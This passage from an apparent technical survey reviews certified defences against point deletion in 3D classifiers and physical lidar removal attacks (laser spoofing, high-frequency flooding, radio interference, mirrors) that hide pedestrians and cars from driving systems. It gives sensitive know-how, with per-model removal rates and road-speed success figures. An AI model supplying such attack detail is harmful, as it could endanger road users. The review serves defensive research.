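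An ordinary attack on a retrained classifier already uses that classifier's gradients. Wu and colleagues note that this puts adversarial training at a disadvantage in their tables, because the attackers of SOR, DUP-Net and IF-Defense could not see the defences they faced.

Even so, a network can score well because its gradients are a poor guide to its weak points, as seems to happen with PointNet++. 3D-ANC should be checked for this, since it raised PointNet's score from 1.6% to 80.2% under a gradient attack without training on any attacked clouds. The same doubt applies to its deletion results, but Huang and colleagues don't report a test with points chosen on another network. They also don't report an attack designed specifically against 3D-ANC, nor do Jung and colleagues for APC or Alonso and colleagues for MAPR.

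An adaptive deletion attack would not need gradients. An attacker could run the query-only version of ISO against the defence and the classifier together. SOR's lack of a gradient would not be an obstacle, but the time needed for repairs might be. IF-Defense takes 3.2 seconds per repair, so trying each of 1,024 points once would take about 55 minutes. Against APC, the same number of repairs would take only about two seconds in total.

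## Defences with a proven limit on deletion

A stronger attack could still defeat any of the repairs and retrained classifiers covered so far. A certificate rules that out up to a stated number of deletions. For a cloud $P$ and a classifier $g$, it consists of a number $t^*$ and a proof that

$$g(P') = g(P) \quad \text{for every } P' \subseteq P \text{ with } |P| - |P'| \le t^*$$

An attacker therefore needs at least $t^* + 1$ deletions to change the label, which is the lower bound that ISO can't provide.

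The proof does not establish that the original label was right, so certified accuracy at $t$ deletions is the share of test objects that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified size is at least $t$. Suppose four objects have certified sizes of 80, 40, 120 and 0, and the classifier mislabels the object with 120. Only the object with 80 counts at 50 deletions, so certified accuracy is 25%. Deleting up to 50 points from each object cannot push accuracy below 25%.

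### Voting over random subsamples

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) gave the first certificate for point clouds that covers deletion. The defence draws many random subsamples of $k$ points from the cloud, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If $k$ is small, most subsamples contain none of the points that an attacker would delete.

Let the cloud have $n$ points, of which the attacker deletes $t$. The probability that a random subsample of the intact cloud avoids all $t$ is

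$$q = \binom{n-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The subsamples of the attacked cloud are exactly the subsamples of the intact cloud that avoid the deleted points. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a subsample of the intact cloud gets the winning label, and $p_2$ the probability for the runner-up. At worst, every subsample that contained a deleted point had voted for the winner. After the deletion, the two probabilities then satisfy

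$$p_1' \ge \frac{p_1 - (1-q)}{q}, \qquad p_2' \le \frac{p_2}{q}$$

and the winner stays ahead if

$$p_1 - p_2 > 1 - q$$

With $n = 2{,}048$, $k = 16$ and $t = 32$, the number of deletions that made the classifier label the man in the winter coat a plant, $q$ is about 0.78, so a lead of slightly more than 0.22 is enough. If 70% of subsamples vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, deleting any set of up to 86 points cannot change the label.

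Liu and colleagues prove the same condition for deletion, except that they round the probability bounds. The true probabilities must be multiples of $1/\binom{n}{k}$, so they round the winner's bound up and the runner-up's bound down to the nearest multiple. With about $4 \times 10^{39}$ possible subsamples, the rounding makes no practical difference.

The other adjustment, for sampling error, has a larger effect. Classifying all $10^{39}$ subsamples is infeasible, so the defence classifies 10,000 and computes a lower bound for $p_1$ and an upper bound for $p_2$. All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability 99.99%. Even if all 10,000 subsamples receive the same label, the lower bound for $p_1$ is only about 0.9987 and the provable lead about 0.9974. The certificate can therefore cover at most around 630 deletions from a cloud of 2,048 points when $k = 16$.

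The table gives the lead that the formula requires for three subsample sizes, again with 2,048 points in the cloud.

| Points per subsample | 32 deleted | 100 deleted | 200 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.96 | out of reach |
| 256 | 0.99 | out of reach | out of reach |

These calculations start from the intact cloud, but a system under attack receives a cloud with points already missing. To know whether restoring up to $t$ points could change the label, its designers need the certificate against added points. If 32 points are missing and the system receives the other 2,016, that certificate requires a lead of 0.29 instead of 0.22.

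### Voting over disjoint groups

*PointCert* replaces the random subsamples with a fixed division of the cloud into $m$ groups. It writes each point's coordinates as text and applies the hash function MD5, which turns the text into a large, random-looking integer. The remainder after dividing this integer by $m$ is the point's group number. The classifier labels each non-empty group, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

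A point's group depends only on its own coordinates, so deleting one point doesn't move any other point to a new group. (This requires hashing the raw coordinates. If the system first rescaled each object to a standard size, losing an outermost point could change every coordinate and reshuffle all the groups.) One deletion therefore alters one group. At worst, that group switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. If the winner has $M_1$ votes and the runner-up $M_2$, the certified size is

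$$t^* = \left\lfloor \frac{M_1 - M_2 - b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $b$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. PointCert settles ties by a fixed order of the labels, because a random choice would make the guarantee random too.

Suppose 230 groups vote "car" and 110 vote "truck". After 59 deletions the count is at worst 171 to 169, so "car" still wins. A sixtieth deletion could tie the vote at 170 each, and "car" would then win only if it comes before "truck" in the tie-breaking order.

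Both papers prove that their formula can't be improved without assumptions about the classifier. The proofs construct an artificial classifier that fails as soon as the limit is exceeded. A trained PointNet probably doesn't behave like that, since losing one point out of 25 will often leave a group's vote unchanged. The real limit for a given object may therefore be much higher than the certified one.

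### Probabilistic and deterministic guarantees

PointCert's certificate is always correct, while PointGuard's can be wrong if the 10,000 subsamples are unrepresentative. *PointCert* argues that this makes probabilistic guarantees inadequate for safety-critical systems that classify objects constantly. At ten scans a second, a system classifies one tracked object 10,000 times in about 17 minutes. With an error probability of 0.0001, it could issue one incorrect certificate in that time.

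Two facts weaken this objection. An incorrect certificate does harm only if an attacker finds a deletion that it wrongly excludes. The error probability can also be made much smaller with little effect on the bound. For a unanimous vote, reducing it from one in 10,000 to one in a billion lowers the provable bound on $p_1$ only from 0.9987 to 0.9976. Liu and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depends on the error probability unless that probability is extremely small.

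Fixing PointGuard's random seed would make it deterministic, but *PointCert* found that this makes the certified accuracy low. In the worst case, a single added point could then affect every subsample, which is very unlikely with random sampling.

### Accuracy lost by classifying from few points

With 400 groups and 10,000 points per cloud, PointCert's classifier receives an average of 25 points at a time. PointGuard's receives 16 by default. If a cup's handle holds 5% of its points, a random 16-point subsample has no points from the handle 44% of the time, and the cup may then look like a vase. The vote can still be correct, but by a smaller margin.

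An ordinary PointNet recognises only a third of objects even when given 64 points. Liu and colleagues therefore train the classifier on subsamples, which substantially raises certified accuracy.

*PointCert* compares training on groups with two alternatives. Using an ordinary classifier unchanged gives the lowest certified accuracy. Adding a completion network that rebuilds a full cloud from each small group before classification gives higher accuracy, but not as high as training on the groups. Completion is meant for customers who can't retrain the classifier they bought. It works best when the completion network learns both to match the true shape and to produce clouds that the classifier labels correctly. Too much weight on the label makes the rebuilt shapes unrealistic and lowers certified accuracy.

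The size of the subsamples or groups sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. A smaller $k$ or a larger $m$ lowers accuracy on intact objects but makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as deletions increase. Certified accuracy also depends on the hash function. When *PointCert* replaced MD5 with a simpler rule based on the mean of a point's coordinates, the groups became less equal in size and certified accuracy fell.

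### Certified accuracy under deletion

Certified results for ModelNet40, with PointNet as the classifier, are as follows.

| Defence | Points in cloud | Points deleted | Share deleted | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, $k = 16$ | 2,048 | 50 | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| PointGuard, $k = 16$ | 2,048 | 100 | 4.9% | 64.3% |
| PointGuard, $k = 16$ | 2,048 | 150 | 7.3% | 53.5% |
| PointCert, 400 groups | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 79% |
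| PointCert, 400 groups | 10,000 | over 200 | over 2.0% | 0% |

The 79% comes from a test in which the attacker could change 50 points in any way. Moving a point can alter two groups, the one it leaves and the one it joins, but deleting a point alters only one, so the same lead in votes covers twice as many deletions. The 0% follows from the formula, because even 400 unanimous votes can't certify more than 200 deletions.

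Each defence's accuracy on intact objects must be at least as high as any of its figures above, so it is at least 73.4% for PointGuard and 79% for PointCert. Liu and colleagues describe PointGuard's accuracy on intact objects as slightly lower than an undefended classifier's.

They also compare PointGuard with DUP-Net, quoting accuracies for DUP-Net of 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% after 50, 100 and 150 deletions. On these figures, PointGuard's proven minimum is only three to four percentage points below DUP-Net's accuracy under one particular attack. But 67.7% is the DUP-Net paper's result for upsampling alone. The complete defence scored 64.3% after 100 deletions, the same as PointGuard's proven minimum.

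The comparison also favours PointGuard because its clouds had 2,048 points and DUP-Net's had 1,024, so 100 deletions removed about 5% of a PointGuard cloud and 10% of a DUP-Net cloud. Liu and colleagues call the setting the same, but their results fit only the larger clouds. They certify 69.7% of objects against 30 modified points, which requires a lead of 0.42 with 2,048 points per cloud. With 1,024 points, certifying against 50 deletions would require a lead of 0.55. Fewer than 69.7% of objects would have met that stricter condition, but they report 73.4%.

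*PointCert* reports higher certified accuracy for its defence than for PointGuard. In its best-known comparison, where the attacker may change 50 points in any way, PointCert scores 79% and PointGuard 0%. The paper set PointGuard's subsamples to 256 points so that both defences would have similar accuracy on intact objects. With subsamples of that size, the formula for modified points requires a lead of about 1.45. No lead can exceed 1, so PointGuard could only score 0%. Fifty deletions would require a lead of 0.73, which some objects could reach.

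At equal subsample size, the formulas require a smaller lead in the vote for PointGuard than for PointCert. With 25 points at a time from a cloud of 10,000, surviving 100 deletions takes a lead of 0.22 for PointGuard and 0.50 for PointCert. PointGuard needs less because a random subsample that contained a deleted point drops out of the vote, while one of PointCert's hashed groups stays in and can vote for the wrong label.

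It isn't clear why PointGuard needed 256 points to match a defence that uses 25. *PointCert* notes that PointGuard tolerates more changes when $k$ is very small but is much less accurate on intact objects, and attributes this to the estimated probabilities. But with 10,000 subsamples, estimation should affect only objects whose lead is below about five percentage points. A hashed group of 25 points is also much like a random sample of 25, so the two votes should be similar. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. PointCert's advantage against deletion in particular is uncertain until someone runs both defences with the same trained classifier.

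PointGuard tolerates more deletions in a denser scan because its certificate depends mainly on the share of the cloud that is missing. PointCert's certificate depends on the number of altered groups, so with 400 groups it never certifies more than 200 deletions. A denser scan puts more points in each group, which can improve the votes but does not raise this limit.

PointCert needs much less computation than PointGuard. It makes 400 classifications per object and passes each point through the network once. PointGuard makes 10,000 classifications by default, which cover 160,000 points in total, or 78 times as many as the original cloud contains. *PointCert* measured less than 0.51 seconds per cloud, which may still be as long as five turns of KITTI's scanner.

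### Are deletion attacks simply weak?

Liu and colleagues found that an undefended classifier's accuracy under ISO was sometimes higher than PointGuard's certified accuracy, and concluded that existing deletion attacks are not strong enough. *PointCert* draws the same conclusion from the high accuracy of every method it tested under deletion. The example in *PointGuard* is consistent with this conclusion, since changing an aeroplane's label took 274 deletions but only 10 additions or 10 modifications. In a similar example from *PointCert*, changing a desk's label took 185 deletions but only two additions or five modifications.

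Better deletion attacks probably exist, since ISO can miss smaller solutions, but these results don't prove it. A certificate gives only a lower bound on accuracy, so the accuracy measured under attack would usually be higher even if the attack were perfect. Deletion may also be harder for the attacker than addition, because an added point can be placed anywhere and dominate many pooled features, whereas deletion can only uncover values that other points already supply.

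The test of PointCert under deletion was weak because the attack couldn't rank the critical points. The attack runs ISO on each group, counts how often each point is critical, and deletes the points with the highest counts. This makes sense for PointGuard, whose subsamples overlap, but in PointCert each point belongs to one group, so every count is 0 or 1. A better attack would look for groups whose vote changes after one deletion and delete points from those groups.

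PointGuard did better than PointCert once the attack had deleted thousands of points. PointCert's groups shrink as points are deleted, while each PointGuard subsample still contains $k$ points as long as at least $k$ remain in the cloud. Neither defence is certified against anywhere near that many deletions.

### Certificates published since 2023

Certificates for deletion have advanced little since PointCert. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, extended subsampling to systems that combine several sensors. They draw a separate random subsample from each sensor's data and classify the combination. For deletion, their condition reduces to PointGuard's with one change:

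$$p_1 - p_2 \ge 1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that the subsample from sensor $i$ avoids every deleted element, and $T$ is the number of sensors. (This leaves out the same tiny rounding terms.) If two sensors each have $q = 0.78$, the required lead rises from 0.22 to about 0.40. If the attacker deletes only lidar points, the camera's $q$ is 1 and the requirement stays at 0.22. The camera may then help by making the votes more consistent, because its picture of the car is intact.

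Wang and colleagues tested the method on emotion recognition in video and road segmentation in paired colour and depth images. In a depth image, a missing lidar return changes a pixel's value instead of removing a point from a list. The theorem covers deleted points, but these tests don't show how well the method would protect a network that takes point clouds as input.

Most other recent certificates for point clouds cover only the movement of points. In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) group points by their role in the overall shape and take a vote among the groups. They certify some objects against a total displacement of up to 0.12, but their proof assumes that no point disappears. For additions and deletions, they名 refer to PointGuard and PointCert. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based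 Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) analyses PointNet layer by layer and certifies it against shifts of up to 0.005 and against transformations of the whole object.

Adding random noise to the coordinates and averaging the predictions gives another certificate against movement. The loss of accuracy can be small, because the classifier still receives every point. At the lowest noise level in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023), PointNet kept 88% accuracy on intact ModelNet40 objects and DGCNN kept 90.4%. But the method requires the same number of points before and after the attack, so it can't certify robustness to deletion.

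*PointCert* suggested extending its method to graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, and other researchers have since done so. *AGNNCert* (2025) builds on a scheme that hashes a graph's edges into groups and takes a vote among the predictions for the resulting subgraphs. According to *AuditVotes* (2025), such schemes certify predictions against a limited number of added or deleted edges, with the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. These results don't carry over directly to DGCNN, even though it links points into a graph, because deleting one point removes all its links and its former neighbours then form new ones.

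### From classifiers to detectors

A detector needs a different kind of certificate because it outputs boxes, not just one label. *Detection as Regression* (2020) describes its method as the first certified defence for object detectors. The method adds noise to an image many times and takes the median of each box coordinate. A bounded attack can move a median only within certain percentiles of the noisy results, which limits how far the box can shift.

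*COMMIT* (2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with lidar. It proves that the detector always reports a vehicle ahead with at least a set confidence, and that the reported box overlaps the true one by at least a set amount. In a driving simulator, *COMMIT* achieved 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified overlap when the vehicle could rotate within set limits. It covers rotation and shifting but not missing points. No certificate against deleting points from a lidar detector's input appears to have been published by late 2026.

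Applying PointCert's groups to a whole scene would not work well. A KITTI scan of 120,000 points would give 400 groups of about 300 points each. A pedestrian at 50 metres has at most about 29 points, so at least 371 groups would contain none of them. Larger subsamples would keep the pedestrian visible but weaken the certificate. If each subsample kept half of the scan, only about one in 1,000 would contain none of ten deleted points, so the detector would need to give the same output on almost every subsample.

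*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) raises a similar concern. It argues that detectors rely mostly on a few regions of the point cloud, so defences that discard much of the input may reduce accuracy on unattacked scenes unless the detectors are trained to use more regions.

Even for a classifier, the certified numbers of deletions are small compared with what attackers might remove at the sensor. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) assumes an attacker who can control up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees and make them appear further away. A classifier that reads only the object's box loses any points that land outside it. With 400 groups, PointCert can certify at most 200 deletions, and only if the vote is unanimous. A pedestrian at 10 metres has at most about 730 points, and to certify 200 deletions from that many, PointGuard with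 $k = 16$ would need a lead of 0.994.

Some removal attacks have no fixed limit on the number of points they can remove. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on lidar, gives each point within an angular sector aimed at the target a chance of being removed. If that sector covers the whole object, the attack can remove every point on it, leaving a classifier no points on which to base its vote.

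## Removing points at the sensor

The attacks described so far delete points from a file. In a car, the scan goes straight from the lidar to the driving software, so editing it would require breaking into the car's computer. An attacker without that access needs a removal attack, which interferes with the lidar's measurement so that genuine points never enter the scan.

Researchers have built working removal attacks, mostly with lasers. In the most realistic test at speed so far, they hid a pedestrian from a lidar on a car driving at 60 km/h on a private road.

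### Scattered points and whole angles

ISO picks points one by one, so it can delete a single point on a car's bonnet and keep its neighbours. A removal attack deletes every point that the beams within some range of angles would have produced, including those on the road and the buildings behind the target.

An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ covers an angle of $2\arctan(w/2d)$. A car 1.8 metres wide covers about 10° at 10 metres and 3.4° at 30 metres, while a pedestrian half a metre wide covers 2.9° and 1° at the same distances. The VLP-16, a 16-beam lidar used in most of the early experiments, records 80 points per degree, so clearing 10° removes up to 800 points from the scan.

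This is wasteful compared with ISO, but the attacker doesn't have to know anything about the network. Deleting scattered points at the sensor would be much harder, because the attacker would have to work out which points matter in a scan they don't have and then hit single beams 0.2° apart.

Few lidars would allow such precision anyway. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine lidar models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* and found that an attacker could place individual false points in a chosen pattern on only one, the VLP-16. Removing points in a chosen pattern would need the same control.

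### False echoes that the software discards

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju et al., 2022) introduced Physical Removal Attacks, which exploit two ordinary rules for handling lidar data. The spinning lidars in the study record only the strongest echo of each pulse by default. Sensors and driving software also discard points that appear very close to the lidar, typically within about a metre, because readings there are unreliable and often come from the car's own roof.

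The attacker's laser sends the lidar a strong false echo that seems to come from inside this zone. The lidar records the false echo in place of the real one, and the filter then discards it, so neither point reaches the detector.

Turning off the software filter would not solve the problem, because the sensor has its own minimum range, which users usually can't change. Recording two echoes per pulse didn't help on the VLP-16 either. But Sato and colleagues note that at least one newer lidar has no minimum range, so the false points might stay in its scans.

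The false echoes have to match the lidar's scan, so the attacker must track where the lidar is pointing. In an indoor test on one stationary VLP-16, Cao and colleagues reliably removed all the points in a sector of up to about 45°, or roughly 3,600 points. Outdoors, the attack weakened as the distance grew to 10 metres, and it removed fewer points by day than at night. Their equipment probably caused much of this, since Sato and colleagues later removed 96.9% of the points across 85° on the same model using better optics.

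Cao and colleagues also mounted the lidar on a car and drove it at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 metres ahead. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases and all of them in 83.6%. These figures don't measure how often a detector missed the cone. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, later found that fooling a detector completely seemed to require removing at least 95% of the points. The attack on the cone reached that level in 89.1% of cases.

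Detectors can also miss an object when some of its points remain. To measure this, Cao and colleagues simulated the attack on 200 easy-to-detect KITTI objects 6 to 28 metres away, widening the missing sector one degree at a time. They tested the neural network PointPillars and the detectors in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems.

| Outcome | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
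| PointPillars' average confidence falls below its threshold | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo's average confidence falls below its threshold | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware has no points left in its cluster | 8° | 23° |
| All points on the object are gone | 8° | 24° |

The Autoware row uses a stricter test than the two rows above it. Autoware's detector groups nearby points into clusters without a neural network, and the researchers counted an object as hidden only when its cluster was empty. The two neural networks failed much earlier, although the researchers did not search for the most damaging angles in the simulation.

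### Adding a camera

A camera still records a pedestrian whose lidar points have been removed, so combining the two sensors might help. Cao and colleagues ran the same simulated attack on three systems that combine them, without changing the camera images. The table gives the percentage of objects each system detected at its default settings.

| Target and missing angle | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
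|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 0° | 73 | 80 | 63 |
| Pedestrian, 2° | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| Pedestrian, 4° | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vehicle, 0° | 72 | 82 | 44 |
| Vehicle, 6° | 37 | 43 | 15 |
| Vehicle, 15° | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The researchers summarise the damage as a fall of 43% to 76%, by which they mean percentage points. The low end of that range does not indicate robustness, because Autoware found only 44% of the vehicles before the attack and its score could not have fallen much further.

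The camera helped so little because these systems don't report an obstacle from camera data alone. Autoware confirms an obstacle only if the camera's detection and the lidar's overlap by at least half, so it drops the obstacle if either detection is missing. Frustum-ConvNet finds candidate regions in the image but needs lidar points to place a 3D box. A system that braked whenever either sensor detected an obstacle should resist this attack better, but with more false alarms.

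### Flooding the receiver

Sato and colleagues introduced high-frequency removal, which does not require the attacker to follow the scan. The attacker's laser fires pulses at the lidar more often than the lidar sends out its own, so a false pulse is likely to arrive whenever the lidar is waiting for an echo.

The false pulses arrive at random times relative to the lidar's own, so the points move to random distances along their beams. For a beam at horizontal angle $\theta$ whose true distance is $d$, the researchers' model amounts to

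$$d' = \begin{cases} u & \text{with probability } p(\theta) \\ d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is a random distance. The scan loses the point if $d'$ falls outside the lidar's working range. Setting $u = 0$ gives the Physical Removal Attack. On the VLP-16, $p(\theta)$ is close to 1 in the middle of the attacked sector and falls towards both edges.

High-frequency removal erases an object's shape but leaves some false points in the scan, so it is not strictly an occlusion attack under the definition used for ISO. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed all five real cars in front of the lidar for over ten seconds.

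The table shows the share of points removed within the affected angles for each of the seven lidars with published removal results. The text below explains the protections.

| Lidar | Protection | Physical Removal Attack | High-frequency removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| VLP-32c | none | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Realsense L515 | random timing | not possible | 91.3% |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | not possible | 79.9% |
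| OS1-32 | random timing | not possible | 43.8% |
| Helios | random timing | not possible | 24.8% |
| XT32 | fingerprinting | not possible | 2.1% |

The low figures for the OS1-32 and the Helios are misleading. The researchers had no laser that matched the OS1-32's wavelength, and the attack affected only 28 of its points, so the result shows little about how well that lidar is protected. The Helios scans an unusually tall field of view, most of it above or below anything on the road. In the central part, the attack removed about as many points as it did on other lidars.

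### Random timing and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer lidars slightly vary when they fire each pulse. Manufacturers introduced this to keep neighbouring lidars from picking up each other's light, but it also blocks Physical Removal Attacks, because the attacker can no longer predict when the next pulse will fire. It doesn't block high-frequency removal, which doesn't need to predict pulses.

Pulse fingerprinting goes further by having the lidar mark its own pulses and ignore returns without the mark. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but the XT32 appears to send its pulses in pairs and vary the gap within each pair. The lidar would then accept a false pulse only if its timing happened to match the gap.

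Sato and colleagues compared these protections in a driving simulator, where a car running Apollo approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. They varied the distance at which the attack started and ran each case ten times. On the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios, every attack that started at least 18 metres (1.6 seconds of driving) from the obstacle caused a crash. Attacks that started at 10 metres caused only one crash on those lidars, presumably because the car was already braking. On the XT32, no attack caused a crash at any distance, although high-frequency removal had hidden a car from Apollo's detector in up to 32% of separate single-scan tests. A driving system tracks objects from scan to scan, so an occasional missed detection does less harm.

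A detector's training data mattered too. Versions of PointPillars trained on two driving datasets, Lyft and nuScenes, could detect a car from as few as ten randomly chosen points, so it was hard to hide a car from them but easy to make them report one that wasn't there. Versions trained on Waymo's dataset or by Apollo had the opposite weakness. Retraining a detector to resist removal may therefore make it report more false objects.

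A stronger, more complex fingerprint needs more pulses per measurement, but eye-safety limits cap the total light. Sato and colleagues estimate that splitting the same energy among $N$ pulses reduces a lidar's range to $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the single-pulse value. Going from two pulses to four would therefore cut the range by about 29%.

In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented an adaptive version of high-frequency removal for use against lidars that fingerprint their pulses. It sends false pulses at a much higher rate, but only while the lidar is scanning the target. The higher rate means that more false pulses match the fingerprint by chance. The attacker has to know roughly where the lidar is pointing, but not when it will fire each pulse.

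Indoors, the adaptive version removed all the points in a sector 20° wide and 16° high on the Hesai AT128, and 96% of them on the XT32. The ordinary version removed at most about 20% on either. Widening the sector reduced the adaptive version's removal rate on the XT32 to 58% at 40° and 38% at 60°. On the AT128, the adaptive version still removed 90% at 60°. In an outdoor test with a stationary XT32, it made Apollo's detector miss a real car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

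A third fingerprinted lidar, the Livox Mid-360, lost all its points in the targeted sector to the ordinary version of the attack. Whether a lidar has fingerprinting therefore matters less than how hard its fingerprint is to match by chance.

### Tests at road speed

In the driving tests, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar along a private road towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The attack equipment stood by the roadside and tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. Sato and colleagues made four runs at each of six speeds. They used the ordinary attack on the Livox Horizon, which has no fingerprinting, and the adaptive attack on the AT128.

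The table gives the results at 60 km/h. "Hidden" is the attack's success rate, and "found" is how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack. Both are percentages.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, hidden | Horizon, found | AT128, hidden | AT128, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 100 | 89 | 100 | 70 |
| 30–40 m | 100 | 100 | 87 | 53 |
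| 20–30 m | 96 | 100 | 50 | 49 |
| 10–20 m | 85 | 100 | 72 | 50 |
| 0–10 m | 85 | 50 | 27 | 32 |

The abstract reports a success rate of at least 96% at 60 km/h down to 20 metres. This result comes from the Horizon and doesn't establish how well the attack works on fingerprinted lidars.

Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. If the pedestrian reappeared at 20 metres and the car took half a second to react, it would travel about 8 metres before it began to brake. Speed made little difference on the Horizon, where the attack also succeeded at least 97% of the time between 20 and 30 metres at every lower speed.

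The sample is small, though. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so at ten scans a second, four runs would give about 24 scans for each row of the table. The 96% would then mean the attack failed in one scan. Scans from the same run also resemble each other, so the 24 scans are not independent trials.

The AT128 results are harder to interpret, because the detector often missed the pedestrian without any attack. Between 20 and 30 metres it missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without the attack and 50% with it, so the attack had no measurable effect there. Below 10 metres the detector seems to have done better under attack, which is implausible and suggests the runs differed in some other way. The adaptive attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, where it hid the pedestrian every time. The researchers attribute its weaker results at shorter range to their equipment, which sometimes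 failed to detect the lidar's light, and they expect better equipment to fix this.

None of these cars was driving itself, but Sato and colleagues ran a separate test in which Autoware drove a small vehicle towards an inflatable SUV. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short. Under high-frequency removal, it failed to detect the inflatable SUV and drove into it. The vehicle moved at up to 5 km/h, and its lidar, a VLP-32c, has neither random timing nor fingerprinting.

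Autoware found obstacles by clustering in this test, so the crash involved no neural network for detecting objects.

### Electromagnetic interference and mirrors

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can remove points with radio-frequency interference instead of a laser. The interference can swamp the circuit that receives the echoes, so the lidar can't pick them out. It can also disturb internal sensors, such as the thermometer, so that fault checks report a problem and the lidar treats its measurements as invalid.

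Jin and colleagues removed points on all five lidars they tested, but erased the whole scan on only two, both older rotating designs. On the other three they removed some of the points, possibly because the interference reached only some of the circuits. They also counted points as removed if they moved by more than a metre on average. They tested the five lidars with the antenna 30 centimetres away, and report hiding a target object from 5 metres away. That is a short range compared with the laser attacks, but interference needs less precise aiming.

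A mirror can remove points without any electronics. It deflects the lidar's beam towards something else, so the lidar records either nothing or a false point behind the mirror. The mirror has to stand between the lidar and the object it hides, and its effect changes with the angle as the car moves.

### From test roads to public roads

Aiming is one of the main practical obstacles. At 100 metres, an error of 1° moves the laser spot by 1.7 metres. Sato and colleagues found that an earlier camera-based method could locate a lidar at 5 metres but not at 10, while their own system tracked one from 110 metres. Their system still assumes a straight, flat road and a known lidar height, because it can turn only from side to side. They argue that fast traffic mostly uses such roads. Other vehicles might also block the laser, but the road was empty during the tests.

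The choice of sensors also limits the conclusions. The strongest results for Physical Removal Attacks come from the VLP-16, a 2016 model without random timing or fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues could not test the lidars Waymo builds for its robotaxis, since these aren't on sale, and they didn't cover lidars with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres. A vehicle may also carry several lidars, but an attacker could use several devices. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also point out that usually only one lidar scans any given area, so hiding one object might require attacking only one sensor.

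The researchers say they see no major technical obstacle to an attack on public roads, but accept that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar in automated cars. Their tests best support this view for lidars without fingerprinting on a straight road. The evidence is weaker for fingerprinted lidars, and nobody in these studies attacked a vehicle that was driving itself at road speed. Software that checks for wide gaps in the scan could also detect the attack.

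## Which parts of a scene a detector depends on

The laser attacks described above are meant to remove every point on an object so that a lidar detector can't detect it. If detectors depend on a few regions of an object, removing only the points in those regions might be enough to hide it. Researchers have tested this by editing recorded scans, so all the attacks in this section are simulated.

A classifier always outputs some label, so deleting points causes an error only if a wrong label then scores higher than the right one. A detector proposes boxes all over the scene, adjusts the position, size and heading of each, gives each a class and a confidence score, and drops the boxes that score below a threshold. Deleting points can therefore make the detector miss a pedestrian by lowering the confidence score of its box below the threshold, even if no other class scores higher.

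Much of this work uses two detectors, SECOND and PointPillars. Both divide the scene into a grid, as VoxNet does with a single object. SECOND uses small voxels and applies 3D convolutions only where there are points, which saves time because most of a road scene is empty. PointPillars uses vertical columns, so it can treat the scene as a flat map and apply faster 2D convolutions.

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds. An object counts as found if a reported box overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The threshold for cars is strict enough that a four-metre car counts as missed if its reported box is the right size but more than about 70 cm too far forward, even though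 a driving system would probably still brake for it.

### Moving random points behind the object

In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Hau, Co and colleagues picked points at random from each object and pushed them further away along their laser beams, so that the points left the object's box but stayed in the scan. They tested the attack on 3,769 KITTI scenes using PointRCNN, which reads the raw points, and Point-GNN, which links them into a graph.

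The table gives average precision, in per cent, for objects of moderate difficulty. This score falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Points moved per object | PointRCNN, cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Point-GNN, cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 88.8 | 70.3 | 64.4 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 43.0 | 39.0 | 78.3 | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| 40 | 54.4 | 35.8 | 24.4 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 36.7 |
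| 100 | 41.0 | 28.5 | 15.8 | 43.9 | 39.2 | 16.1 |
| 200 | 31.1 | 19.0 | 9.4 | 28.0 | 26.6 | 3.7 |

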